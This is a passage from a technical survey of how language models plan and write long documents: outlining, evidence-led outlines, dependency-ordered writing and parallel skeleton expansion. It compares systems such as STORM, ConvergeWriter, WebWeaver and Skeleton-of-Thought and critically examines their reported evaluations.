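The researchers then used AgentWrite to create 6,000 training examples, each 2,000 to 32,000 words long. Models trained on these examples could write more than 10,000 words, reportedly with no loss of quality. Developers can therefore train a model to have one benefit of outlining, greater length, so that it needs the outline less.

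Outlines can also lengthen short texts. *FoRAG* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had a model answer questions from web pages. The model first chose a pattern, such as "cause and effect" or "compare and contrast", and wrote an outline to fit it. It then wrote the answer from the question, the retrieved passages and the outline. In the English training set, the average answer grew from 151 tokens to 409. The outline may not account for all of the increase, because GPT-4 wrote the new answers and the old ones came from an existing dataset.

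Cai and colleagues credit the outline with making answers more coherent and helpful. They needed a separate round of training, which rewarded statements supported by the web pages, to make the answers more factual.

### STORM

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces STORM, a system that researches a topic on the web and writes an encyclopedia article about it. STORM does much of its work before writing the outline. It looks up Wikipedia articles on related topics and uses their tables of contents to come up with five perspectives on the subject, then adds a sixth that covers the basic facts. For an Olympic opening ceremony, an event planner might ask about transport and budgets, which a general reader would not think of.

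For each perspective, the model simulates an interview of up to five rounds, playing both a Wikipedia writer and an expert. The writer asks a question, which the model breaks into search queries. A filter removes sources that are unreliable by Wikipedia's standards, and the expert answers from the rest. The writer often bases the next question on that answer.

The model then drafts an outline from the topic alone and revises it after reading the interviews. The outline consists only of headings and subheadings. For each section, the software uses the section's headings to search the sources collected during the interviews, and the model writes the section from the results, with citations. Because the model writes the sections in parallel, it can't read the others while writing one, and the same fact may appear in several. The model then reads the combined article and deletes repetition. Finally,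 it summarises the entire article to produce the lead.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors rated articles on 20 topics, with two editors for each topic. They compared STORM with a simpler system that also wrote section by section from an outline, but did its research with plain searches instead of interviews. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good.

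| Aspect | Simpler system | STORM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.63 | 4.03 | 0.077 |
| Organisation | 3.25 | 4.00 | 0.005 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.15 | 0.347 |
| Coverage | 3.58 | 4.00 | 0.084 |
| Verifiability | 3.85 | 3.80 | 0.843 |

The editors preferred the STORM article in 26 of 40 comparisons. Organisation was the only aspect with a clear difference between the systems, but it was also the one on which the editors agreed least. Both systems used outlines, so the ratings are better evidence about STORM's research than about the value of outlining.

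Another experiment came closer to testing the outline itself by having GPT-4 write the entire article from the topic and the interviews, with no outline. An LLM judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human readers, rated the results from 1 to 5. Without the outline, relevance fell from 4.45 to 3.35 and coverage from 4.88 to 4.37. Organisation rose slightly in the paper's figures, from 4.82 to 4.87, although Shao and colleagues report that quality dropped on every measure.

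That exception may not mean much, because the judge was probably not very sensitive to organisation. The same judge gave the simpler system 4.79 for organisation, almost level with STORM, although the editors saw the largest difference between the two systems there. Relevance and coverage fell a lot, but removing the outline also removed the separate call for each section and its search for sources. A single call given the same sources might have done better.

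STORM is an outline-first system that writes an article's lead after its body, which makes the lead an early example of body-first generation. Shao and colleagues include a lead because Wikipedia articles have one, and they don't claim that writing it last improves it. Still, the call that writes the lead can read the finished body, which is necessary for the lead to benefit from being written last. The editors rated whole articles, so we can't tell from their scores whether the leads did benefit.

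Even a lead that summarizes the body accurately would repeat its mistakes. A small language model classified about 85% of the sentences in STORM's articles as supported by their cited sources. When one of the researchers checked the failures in ten articles, the most common problem was an unjustified link between pieces of information. In one case, STORM turned a source's information about religion in Hawaii into a statement about the town of Lahaina, which the source doesn't mention. Seven of the ten editors complained about emotional or biased wording, which STORM tended to pick up from its web sources, but all ten agreed that STORM could help them prepare an article.

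### Seven frameworks compared in 2026

These human evaluations used models from 2024 or earlier, some of which could barely sustain a story without help. The results in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) are less favorable to outlines. Song ran seven methods on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Three of the methods make no outline. One calls the model once, another adds an instruction to think step by step, and the third drafts a text and revises it using its own feedback. The other four are planning frameworks. CogWriter plans in blocks, Dome in five acts, and StoryWriter in events. SuperWriter lists paragraphs, each with a fixed word count.

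DeepSeek-V4-Flash also served as the judge. It scored the outlines from 1 to 5 and the finished texts from 0 to 10, using two sets of criteria called HANNA and WriteJudge.

| Method | Outline | Text, HANNA | Text, WriteJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| Single call | 2.76 | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| Single call, step by step | 2.95 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
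| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| Dome | 3.59 | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| Draft and revise | 3.03 | 5.50 | 6.06 |

All four planning frameworks got higher outline scores than the other methods. The plain call had the lowest outline score, but its finished text came second on HANNA, behind one of the planning frameworks, and first on WriteJudge.

The table gives no sign that better outlines lead to better texts, since methods with higher overall outline scores don't tend to have higher overall text scores. The rank correlation between the outline column and the HANNA column is zero, and with WriteJudge it is about −0.29. Song does report moderate correlations, between 0.43 and 0.58, for related pairs of outline and text scores.

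The outline scores are questionable, partly because it is hard to know what an outline score means for a method that doesn't make an outline. The paper's appendix also gives ratings from a larger sample of about 89 cases, on a scale from 1 to 10, and there the planning frameworks as a group have no advantage. Averaged over the study's three text lengths, SuperWriter's outlines score 6.8, Dome's and the plain call's both score 6.4, and CogWriter's score 6.0.

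The text scores are based on only nine outputs per method and vary a lot. On HANNA, the standard deviation is 0.91 for SuperWriter and 1.59 for the plain call. If the outputs were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.6, which is larger than the difference itself. On WriteJudge, the gap is only 0.09. Song describes such results as directional patterns and did not test their significance.

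SuperWriter scored higher than the plain call on HANNA for single chapters (6.83 to 5.72) but lower for whole books (5.89 to 6.22), where one would expect an outline to help most. The plain call also scored slightly higher on WriteJudge for whole books. Each of these figures is an average of just three outputs. The planning methods tended to write more. At book length, SuperWriter averaged 19,835 characters and StoryWriter 28,307, compared with 10,630 for the plain call. SuperWriter's output length varied more than that of any other method, despite its fixed word counts.

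The design of the test probably favoured the plain call. Normally, a framework gets a short premise and must generate the rest. Here, each method received an existing text, extracted an outline from it and wrote a long text again. A finished chapter in the prompt already shows what to cover and in what order, so an outline adds little.

Song also ran the planning frameworks without some of their parts, switching off SuperWriter's refinement stage and CogWriter's list of constraints and not implementing StoryWriter's writing stage. Using one model as both writer and judge is another weakness. A general bias toward its own style would not favour any one method, because the same model wrote every text, but the model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes when writing.

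The comparison shows why researchers should test the finished text even when the outline scores well. It also makes a plain single call to the model a baseline that any new planning framework ought to beat. But it has too many limitations to show that outlines are useless to a 2026 model.

### How an outline moves the commitment

An outline fixes the order of a document, the topics it covers and, if the items carry word counts, roughly how long each part should be. Changing any of these at this stage means editing one line instead of a chapter. Everything that the items don't mention stays open. If a bakery's report on vans has one section on leasing and another on buying, and separate calls expand them, one section may be based on a van lasting five years and the other on eight, because neither heading gives a lifespan. Re3 used a list of facts about each character to try to catch the same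 kind of conflict in fiction.

An outline also commits the model to a guess about text that doesn't exist yet. A model that writes the opening first has to guess too, but a model writing an outline does so earlier and in fewer words.

A short outline is a safer guess at what the document will say, provided it sticks to topics. For example, "Compare the costs over five years" commits the report to answering a question without fixing the answer. If the outline says "Leasing is cheaper" instead, the model may have chosen that answer before calculating the costs, which makes it no more reliable than if it had appeared in the report's opening.

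A wrong answer may do more harm in an outline than in the opening of a report written in one pass. In the one-pass report, the calculation may still contradict the opening and expose the mistake. If the wrong conclusion is in the outline, the prompts for the opening, the calculation and the recommendation may all include it, so these parts are more likely to agree and hide the mistake. A controller like DOC's would make this worse, because it keeps each passage close to its outline item even when the item is false.

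A more detailed outline contains more items that can be false. If each factual item has an independent 95% chance of being right, five items are all right about 77% of the time, and twenty items about 36% of the time. The obvious remedies are to work out the facts before outlining or to revise the outline as the text develops.

Evidence can contradict the plan for a report, but this problem rarely arises in fiction, because the writer decides what happens. If the storyline has Carrie hurting her leg, then she hurts her leg. The human evaluations of Plan-and-Write, Re3 and DOC therefore measured the benefits of committing to a plan early but hardly tested the main drawback. They are a poor guide to how well the approach works for reports.

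An outline made only of topics avoids false conclusions but gives the model little to use in the introduction. If the model expands the introduction first, it has headings but no findings. It can either describe what the report will discuss, which is safe but not very informative, or guess the findings, which brings back front-matter commitment. STORM's outline also contains only headings, but this doesn't affect the lead because the model writes the lead from the finished article.

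## Outlines drawn from evidence or revised during writing

A model that outlines a report before reading its sources has to predict what they will contain. If it plans a section on second-hand vans and the search finds nothing about them, it can drop the section, pad it or invent the contents. Some systems avoid this by searching before they outline. Others revise the outline as they search, or plan each part just before writing it.

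### Outlining after the search

*ConvergeWriter* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finishes its research before it plans anything. The model generates keywords for the topic, the software looks them up on Wikipedia, and the model selects the relevant articles. For each article selected, the model generates more keywords, and the software searches again.

The next step sorts the documents by subject. An embedding model turns each document into a long list of numbers, so that documents on similar subjects end up close together, and a standard algorithm called k-means divides them into k groups. The software tries several values of k and scores each result with the silhouette coefficient. If a document's average distance is a from the others in its group and b from those in the nearest other group, its score is

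s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A document with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. A score near zero means the document would fit almost as well in the other group. The software keeps the value of k with the highest average score.

The model then summarises each document, condenses those summaries into one per group, and writes the outline from the group summaries. Each chapter except the introduction and conclusion must match exactly one group. The model writes each of these chapters separately, using the most relevant documents from that chapter's group. ConvergeWriter is body-first as well as outline-first, because the model writes the introduction and conclusion after reading all the chapters. It then polishes the whole article.

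ConvergeWriter bases its outline on retrieved documents rather than on the topic alone, so every chapter starts with some sources. Ji and colleagues say this keeps the text strictly within the evidence, but their chapter prompt lets the model use its own knowledge when the documents don't cover a point.

Even when the model has the sources, the outline can't safely state a conclusion that nobody has worked out yet. Research for the bakery's report might turn up lease prices, purchase prices and repair costs, but the model would still have to do the calculation.

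*RAPID* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a much smaller search, mainly to find out what the topic is. It then searches about 2.6 million Wikipedia outlines for ones on similar topics, which the model uses as examples for its own outline. Even a quick search can prevent serious mistakes, such as when STORM's simulated interviews about the album *Vultures 1* digressed to the birds.

### How well the sources support the text

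On 30 topics, Ji and colleagues measured the claim support rate, the share of checked factual claims that the retrieved sources support. A language model picked up to three claims from each segment of an article and compared each with the five closest documents the method had saved. On 60 topics, an LLM judge also rated relevance, breadth, depth and novelty from 0 to 5.

The comparison included STORM and OmniThink, which builds a tree of information about the topic before outlining. A simpler pipeline wrote an outline using retrieved documents, then searched again for each section and expanded it. The one-pass method retrieved sources once and wrote the whole article in a single call. The quality column is the average of the judge's four ratings for articles by Qwen3-32B, an open model.

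| Method | Supported claims | Claim support rate | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvergeWriter | 589 of 818 | 0.720 | 4.86 |
| One pass from retrieved sources | 582 of 815 | 0.714 | 4.62 |
| OmniThink | 472 of 920 | 0.513 | 4.33 |
| STORM | 803 of 1,590 | 0.505 | 4.53 |
| Simple outline, then expansion | 148 of 2,603 | 0.057 | 4.16 |

ConvergeWriter did much better than the other outline methods. It is unusual in giving each chapter a set of documents that the search has already found. But the other methods also use evidence in their outlines. STORM revises its outline after the interviews, OmniThink gathers information first, and even the simple pipeline uses retrieved documents for its outline. Ji and colleagues' explanation, that the other methods do worse because their outlines come before the evidence, is therefore too simple. The results suggest that text tends to be less well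 supported when its outline is less closely tied to the sources.

The figure of 0.057 is so low that it probably reflects a problem with that pipeline. Gu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 topics, using an automatic fact-checker. With GPT-4o, the checker accepted 56.8% of the claims in one-pass articles and 46.2% in articles from a simple outline-and-expand method. The outline method also scored lower with the other two models, by about 3 and 5 percentage points. These differences are in the same direction as Ji's but far smaller.

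ConvergeWriter and one-pass writing differ by only 0.006. If the claims were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.022, so the test gives no real evidence that the evidence-led outline improved support. ConvergeWriter has a larger lead on a coarser measure, which counts a paragraph as supported if either of the two closest documents supports it. With Qwen3-32B, 70.5% of ConvergeWriter's paragraphs were supported, compared with 62.0% for one-pass writing. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, which wrote without extended reasoning, the figures were 80.1% and 36.7%. An evidence-led outline may therefore help a weak model more than a strong one.

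These percentages depend heavily on which model checks the paragraphs. With Qwen3-8B, ConvergeWriter's share was only 40.3% and the one-pass method's was 34.9%, though ConvergeWriter still scored higher.

A high support rate can also come from making safer claims. In an article about AI and copyright, STORM wrote that the US Copyright Office had rejected a portfolio of AI-generated art in 2023, which none of its saved documents mentioned. ConvergeWriter discussed authorship more generally and made no such claim. The checker found support for 30 of ConvergeWriter's 33 claims and 37 of STORM's 59. Since the checker used only each method's own documents, it would count a true statement from the model's memory as unsupported.

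ConvergeWriter has a clearer lead in judged quality, but the judge was Qwen3-32B, the same model that wrote the articles. Almost all of ConvergeWriter's advantage over one-pass writing came from novelty, where it scored 4.58 to 3.72. On the other qualities, the two methods scored within 0.04 of each other. With a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the overall gap was about the same size, but it came from breadth and depth as well as novelty, and the one-pass articles scored slightly higher on relevance.

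Length may explain part of this. The average ConvergeWriter article was about 2.4 times as long as the average one-pass article, which leaves more room for breadth and depth. But length alone didn't guarantee high scores, because the simple pipeline wrote by far the longest articles and got the lowest scores from both judges. Ji and colleagues report the lengths in words, with an average of 22,629 for ConvergeWriter, but the unit is probably characters, because the polishing call has to read the whole article within a 24,000-token limit and 22,629 English words would not normally fit.

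To test the grouping step, the researchers replaced the clusters with five equal slices of the document list. Quality fell from 4.86 to 4.58, slightly below one-pass writing, and most of the drop was again in novelty. This version still searched before outlining, so collecting evidence first was not enough to raise the quality score. The researchers did not report how the change affected claim support.

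The models were small by 2026 standards, and the 24,000-token limit restricted how much text any method could use. STORM and OmniThink had only 12,000 tokens for each research round. With a larger limit, one-pass writing could use more of the sources, so its results might improve.

### Revising the outline between searches

Searching before outlining also has a weakness, because the search has little to direct it. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) therefore alternates between searching and outlining. At each step, a planner (a language model with access to a search engine) chooses to search again, rewrite the outline or stop. After a search, another model summarises the useful pages for the planner and stores numbered quotations and data from them. The planner cites these by number in the outline, so that each heading lists its own evidence.

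The planner draws a first outline z₁ from p(z₁ | e₁), where e₁ is the evidence so far. A search guided by that outline adds evidence e₂, and the planner then draws a new outline from p(z₂ | z₁, e₁, e₂).

One test question asked about warning signs in Parkinson's disease and ways to improve daily life after deep brain stimulation, a surgical treatment. The planner searched four times before writing its first outline. One source described how sudden relief from symptoms can disturb a patient's sense of identity and change the relationship with a spouse who has been their carer. The outline included both effects, although the question had mentioned neither.

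RAPID also revises its outline after searching, but it shows the model only the titles of the search results and asks it which sections to add or delete. Titles may reveal a missing topic, but they are unlikely to help the model correct a false statement in the outline.

WebWeaver's writer works from the top of the report down, one section at a time. It loads the evidence listed for a section, writes the text and clears the evidence before moving on, while keeping the earlier sections in context. It therefore writes the introduction before the body. It has a detailed outline to draw on, averaging 4,876 tokens in one set of tests, but it can't check the introduction against sections it hasn't written yet.

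Those tests used DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks written by experts. An LLM judge compares each report with a reference report, and a score above 50 means the judge rated the new report higher. With Claude Sonnet 4, WebWeaver scored 50.58, against 49.71 for Google's research system and 46.45 for OpenAI's. Its citations were accurate 93.4% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Google's system and 75.0% for OpenAI's. These systems were current in September 2025.

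The method needs a capable model. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 25% of the citations were accurate. Li and colleagues raised this to 85.9% by fine-tuning the model on about 3,000 successful examples of the planning and writing process.

They also tested the effect of further outlining on tasks for which the planner had completed three rounds. The writer produced a report from each round's outline in the same way. From the first round to the third, the reports' scores rose from 48.85 to 50.82 for comprehensiveness and from 46.33 to 48.35 for insight. The outlines' scores, on a separate scale, rose from 81.9 to 92.3.

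WebWeaver's experiments come closest to testing revision here, but they don't isolate its effect. The planner alternates between outlining and searching, so later outlines could benefit from more evidence as well as more revision. A fair comparison would include an outline written in a single step from all the evidence, p(z | e₁, e₂), which WebWeaver does not report. The experiment also excludes tasks on which the planner stopped sooner, where further revision might have helped less.

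Limiting the writer's input seems to have mattered more. The writer's insight score fell from 50.02 to 42.72, and its citation accuracy from 93.4% to 86.7%, when its input contained all the stored evidence instead of only the evidence for the current section.

### Planning one part at a time

Flexible planning is easier to test in fiction because no new evidence arrives halfway through. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outlining*, tested a system that splits writing into retrieval tasks (fetching information), reasoning tasks (making decisions) and composition tasks (adding text). Stories need only reasoning and composition.

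The system starts with a single composition task for the whole document. It repeatedly takes the available task nearest the top of the tree. If the task is simple enough, the system carries it out immediately. Otherwise, it splits the task into smaller ones and returns to it when they are complete. Some tasks have to wait for the results of others. When the system splits a composition task, the last of the smaller tasks must also be a composition task, so that planning leads to text.

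In one example, the system plans a 5,000-word story about a couple and their dog in a snowbound cabin, where an encounter with a bear turns out to be a dream. It designs the characters, setting and plot, then divides the writing into five sections. It can write the opening directly, but it splits the more complicated next section into dinner, a conversation and bedtime, with a reasoning task before each scene. Because the plan already includes the dream, the system can plant hints of it in the opening. It works out the details of dinner only when it reaches that section.

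Xiong and colleagues tested the system on prompts from a collection of 230 stories, asking for 2,000 words each time. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the stories in pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into scores. Leaving out ties, a method with twice another's score should win about two comparisons for every one it loses. Agents' Room, one of the methods in the table, uses separate models for planning and writing.

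| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.143 | 2.852 |
| Whole plan in one step | 1.100 | 0.918 |
| Recursive planning without task types | 0.717 | 0.512 |
| Agents' Room | 0.869 | 0.694 |
| Single call | 0.270 | 0.025 |

The version that plans everything in one step comes closest to isolating the benefit of planning during writing. It scores lower than the full system, which suggests that leaving details until later helps, but the full system can also plan in more depth and make more model calls. Separating these effects would require a version that builds an equally detailed tree before writing anything.

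The version without task types still split its tasks recursively, but it scored lower than the one-step plan. Recursive splitting therefore seems to have helped only when the model also had to label each task and follow different rules for each type.

Both writing models date from 2024. At 2,000 words, the full system and Agents' Room performed about equally on more than half of the samples. The full system's advantage grew at 4,000 and 8,000 words, where a plan that can change should help more.

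The same researchers used OpenAI's o1-preview to judge reports. With GPT-4o as the writer, the full system scored 4.79 out of 5 for depth, against 4.30 for STORM and 3.74 for a version with the search tool but without recursive planning. That version lacks more than the ability to plan late, so its score is weaker evidence about when to plan than the result for the one-step story plan. With DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it writes, removing recursive planning lowered novelty by only 0.08, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o. However, DeepSeek-R1's scores were so close to 5 that a larger difference might not have shown up.

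A sample report about DeepSeek-R1 shows that a document can still have problems with its order after all this planning. Its introduction promises a discussion of market positioning, but no section heading mentions that subject, and the numbering jumps from section IV to section VII. Xiong and colleagues don't explain the gap or say in what order the system wrote the sections, so it isn't clear whether it wrote the introduction too early.

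### Writing sections in order of dependence

An outline lists sections in the order people will read them, which may not be the best order for writing them. RAPID prompts the model to identify, for each top-level section, which other sections should be written first. The software then arranges the sections in topological order, so each one comes after all the sections it depends on. According to the prompt, a background section depends on no other sections, while an introduction or conclusion depends on all of them.

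Suppose the bakery's report has sections for the introduction, the assumptions, the cost of leasing, the cost of buying and the recommendation. The table shows one possible set of dependencies among them.

| Section, in reading order | Needs | Writing step |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | All four other sections | 4 |
| Assumptions | Nothing | 1 |
| Cost of leasing | Assumptions | 2 |
| Cost of buying | Assumptions | 2 |
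| Recommendation | Both cost sections | 3 |

At the start, the model can write only the assumptions section, because every other section depends on one that hasn't been written yet. Once the assumptions are written, separate calls can write both cost sections at the same time. The recommendation comes next. The introduction depends on all four, so the model writes it last and the software puts it at the top.

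The order also helps to keep the body consistent, because both cost calculations can use the van's lifespan from the assumptions section.

The rule about introductions and conclusions needs an exception, because if each had to wait for the other, neither could be started. The bakery's report avoids this problem because its recommendation doesn't need the introduction. If the model fails to produce a usable plan, which Gu and colleagues say is rare, RAPID writes the sections in parallel, and the introduction would lose the benefit of being written last.

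Ten volunteers compared articles by RAPID and STORM on 20 topics and preferred RAPID's in 27 of 40 judgments. They rated RAPID's articles higher for relevance (4.25 to 3.75 out of 5) and organisation (4.03 to 3.80), but slightly lower for interest. Some of the gap in relevance may come from cases like *Vultures 1*, where STORM got the topic wrong, rather than from the writing order. RAPID used about 44,000 tokens per article, and STORM about 61,000.

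To test the effect of writing order, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o write all the sections in parallel. An LLM judge's rating for organisation fell from 4.61 to 4.47, and the share of claims that the fact-checker accepted fell from 48.8% to 45.0%. The experiment changes how the model expands the outline and does not test outline revision. It also doesn't compare dependency order with ordinary reading order, in which later sections could also use earlier ones.

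The researchers give an example plan for an article about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The outline has no introduction and starts with the background. All 12 dependencies run from an earlier section to a later one, so a model could satisfy them all by writing the sections in the order they appear.

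## Expanding a skeleton in parallel

In RAPID, the model writes a section only after it has written the sections it depends on. Two years earlier, *Skeleton-of-Thought* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a very short outline, called a skeleton, and then expand all its points at the same time, mainly to get answers faster. Anthropic's Claude took 22 seconds to answer one of the paper's example questions in the ordinary way and 12 seconds with a skeleton.

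### The method

Skeleton-of-Thought works with an ordinary model and needs no extra training. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model for a numbered list of 3 to 10 points that would answer the question, with 3 to 5 words for each point.
2. Use a simple text search to split the list into its points.
3. Prepare a separate prompt for each point, containing the question, the whole skeleton and an instruction to write one or two sentences on that point only.
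4. Run all these prompts at once.
5. Join the results in the order of the skeleton.

The first prompt ends with "1." so that the model continues a numbered list instead of starting an essay. For most of the models, the prompt also includes two sample skeletons. One sample, for a question about cutting carbon emissions, lists energy conservation, efficient transportation, home energy efficiency, reduced water consumption, a sustainable diet and sustainable travel.

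### Why writing in parallel saves time

To produce each token, the hardware has to move the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, and moving them takes longer than the arithmetic. If the hardware processes six texts as a batch, one pass through the weights produces six tokens instead of one and takes only slightly longer. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet can send the six calls at the same time and leave the batching to the provider.

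The user waits for the skeleton and then for the slowest expansion. With T₀ as the time for the skeleton and T₁ to T_B as the times for the B points, the total is

T = T₀ + max(T₁, …, T_B)

Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, so an ordinary answer of 600 tokens takes 12 seconds. With Skeleton-of-Thought, the model spends 0.8 seconds on a skeleton of 40 tokens. It then expands six points, five of them to 90 tokens and one to 150. The longest takes 3 seconds, so the answer is complete after 3.8 seconds, about 3.2 times as fast. (This ignores the time needed to read the prompts and the slight delay from batching.)

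The time saved depends on how evenly the text is divided among the points. With 100 tokens for every point, the answer would be ready after 2.8 seconds. If one point ran to 500 tokens, the user would wait 10.8 seconds and save almost no time. StableVicuna-13B, one of the models that Ning and colleagues tested, had this problem. It did not keep its expansions brief as requested, and for many kinds of question its longest expansion could be as long as an entire normal answer.

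The method saves time but uses more input tokens, because every expansion call repeats the question, the instructions and the skeleton. If these come to 150 tokens, six expansions add 900 tokens of input, and many providers charge for them. The time saved depends on spare server capacity. A busy server already fills its batches with requests from many users, so the extra calls compete with those requests.

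### Results from 2023

Ning and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude, on 80 questions in nine categories. Eight of the models answered more than twice as fast on average, and the largest average speed-up was 2.39 times. The figures for the nine open models are estimates based on speeds measured at different batch sizes and text lengths.

GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each parallel answer with a normal one twice, swapping the order the second time. Under both scoring schemes, the parallel answer was no worse in about 60% of comparisons and worse in about 40%. It was better in 45.8% under the more generous scheme but only 29.5% under the stricter one, where it was therefore worse more often than better. The more generous scheme left out mathematics and coding, where the method is weak, so the two figures don't cover the same questions.

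More detailed ratings showed gains in diversity and relevance and losses in coherence and immersion. Ning and colleagues credit the gains to the skeleton, which makes the model consider several aspects of a question and leave out filler. Length may also have helped, because with most models the parallel answers were between one and two times as long as the normal ones, and LLM judges often favour longer text. The researchers did not use human judges, because people could easily recognise the parallel answers by their format.

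The method did well on general, common-sense and knowledge questions, role-play and counterfactuals. It did badly on writing, mathematics, coding and Fermi questions, which ask for a rough numerical estimate. Claude was among the models with the worst results, partly because its normal answers were already good. All 12 models are now several generations old, and a skeleton may improve a stronger model's answers even less.

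### Choosing which questions to split

To avoid using skeletons for the weak categories, Ning and colleagues added a router, a step that selects either the skeleton method or a normal answer for each question. In one version, GPT-4 classifies whether the answer should be a list of independent points, a list in which later points rely on earlier ones, or not a list. Only questions of the first kind get a skeleton.

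The other version uses RoBERTa, a small language model with 120 million parameters, which the researchers trained on 1,030 labelled questions. The training penalised splitting an unsuitable question more heavily than failing to split a suitable one, because the first mistake spoils the answer while the second only slows it down.

The researchers also labelled the test questions. The table shows how many questions each router selected for splitting and, in brackets, how many of those the researchers considered suitable. WizardLM is a second, more varied set of questions.

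| Question set | Suitable according to people | GPT-4 router | RoBERTa router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 80 questions | 37 | 42 (37) | 38 (32) |
| WizardLM, 218 questions | 58 | 121 (55) | 52 (27) |

With either router, the model answered many of the mathematics, coding, writing and Fermi questions normally, which greatly improved the quality of those answers but reduced the overall speed-up. More than half of the WizardLM questions that GPT-4 chose to split were unsuitable by the researchers' labels, while RoBERTa missed more than half of the suitable ones. Many of these questions were ambiguous even to people. The router also has to judge whether the points of an answer depend on each other before the model has written any of them.

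### Why the points don't fit together

In Skeleton-of-Thought, the model expands each point in a separate call that includes the skeleton but none of the text written for the other points. If a new idea comes up in the text for the second point, the model can't use it in the third or revise the skeleton to fit it.

The sample skeleton about carbon emissions shows how parallel expansion causes repetition. "Energy conservation" overlaps with "home energy efficiency", and "efficient transportation" overlaps with "sustainable travel". Separate calls may both recommend insulation because neither has the other's text in its context. A model that writes the points in order has its earlier text in context and can avoid repeating the recommendation. STORM, which also writes its sections in parallel, needs a later pass to remove repetition.

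Parallel expansion also handles openings and conclusions badly. In one-pass generation, the model can read the body when it writes the conclusion. In parallel expansion, it has to write a point like "overall recommendation" without seeing any of the arguments, as it would an introduction, and the skeleton's three to five words per point are rarely enough to state a conclusion.

*Adaptive Skeleton Graph Decoding* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was asked how many times the average person blinks in a lifetime. In the Skeleton-of-Thought answer, the first point put life expectancy at 72.6 years, but the last multiplied by "about 79 years", which it described as the figure determined earlier. The last point also labeled the result as the total number of blinks without giving the number.

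### Letting some points wait

Jin, Wu and colleagues responded with Skeleton Graph Decoding. The model still lists up to eight points, but it also gives the numbers of the points that each one depends on. The software expands each point after the points it depends on are finished, and adds their text to its prompt. RAPID later expanded whole sections in order of dependence too.

In a sample skeleton about preparing for a marathon, the model can start expanding the points on the training schedule, gear, cross-training and nutrition at the same time. It has to finish the schedule before it starts on building up mileage, and both the schedule and the nutrition plan before it starts on tapering before the race.

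If D(i) is the set of points that point i depends on, that point is finished at

Fᵢ = Tᵢ + max Fⱼ, for j in D(i)

counting from the end of the skeleton. The user waits T₀ plus the largest Fᵢ. With no dependencies, this is the Skeleton-of-Thought formula. If every point depends on the one before, the times simply add up, and the model has written the skeleton for no gain in speed.

On the question about blinking, GPT-4 Turbo now carried its figures forward. It multiplied 15 blinks a minute by 16 waking hours to get 14,400 a day, then 5,256,000 a year and 378,432,000 in 72 years. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation used only the lower end of the range given in the first point, 15 to 20 blinks a minute. With 20, the total would be about 505 million. Passing text from point to point makes an answer consistent, but it also carries any poor early choice into the later points.

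To save time, the method also has the model rate the difficulty of each point, and the software gives the easy ones to a smaller model. The researchers tested versions with and without this feature, using four large models and the same 80 questions as Ning and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. They report net win rates, the percentage of questions on which a method beats normal generation minus the percentage on which it loses.

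| Version | Average net win rate | Lost comparisons | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for every point | 46% | 16% | 1.57 |
| Small model for easy points | 33% | 24% | 1.69 |

Skeleton-of-Thought was faster but lost 47.8% of its comparisons with normal generation, so sharing text between points seems to have helped a lot. Using a small model for the easy points gave up much of that benefit for a little extra speed. It also reduced coherence with Miqu-70B, an open model. The version that used the large model throughout had a net win rate of 18.6% for coherence, while the two-model version and Skeleton-of-Thought both did poorly.

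The speed-ups are not comparable with those of Ning and colleagues, because Jin, Wu and colleagues measured tokens per second. By that measure, an answer that is twice as long counts as equally fast even if the user waits twice as long for it. Both versions remained weak on mathematics and coding, where each point tended to depend on the one before. On these questions, the method ran slightly slower than normal generation. Vicuna-33B, the smallest of the four large models, also became slower, because it spent less time waiting on memory and the method therefore had less time to save.

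### Teaching a model to mark independent passages

In both skeleton methods, the model has to divide the whole answer into points before writing any of it. Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Keep a Promise*, trained a model to choose the divisions as it writes. Their system, PASTA, adds a few special marks to the model's vocabulary. When the model reaches a passage that it could write separately, it inserts a "promise", which names the topic and estimates the length. The software starts a second thread to write that passage, while the main thread continues with the text after it. The length estimate determines the position in the document from which the main thread continues.

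The main thread can't read the promised passages until it inserts another mark, which makes it wait for them to finish. In one example, the model has to find the length of a line segment. One thread extracts the coordinates of the endpoints while another writes out the formula. The main thread waits for both and then uses their text to calculate the length.

PASTA can therefore write a conclusion that takes account of the parallel passages, but it doesn't do the same for an introduction. A promised passage can draw only on the main text that existed when its thread started, so an introduction written this way would still be written without access to the body.

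The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash add marks to about 87,000 existing answers, using seven examples annotated by people as a guide. They then trained Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, on the marked answers. This first version started many threads, but much of their text was redundant, so running them in parallel didn't save much time.

A second round of training corrected this. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and the software ranked them by

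score = speed-up + λ × quality

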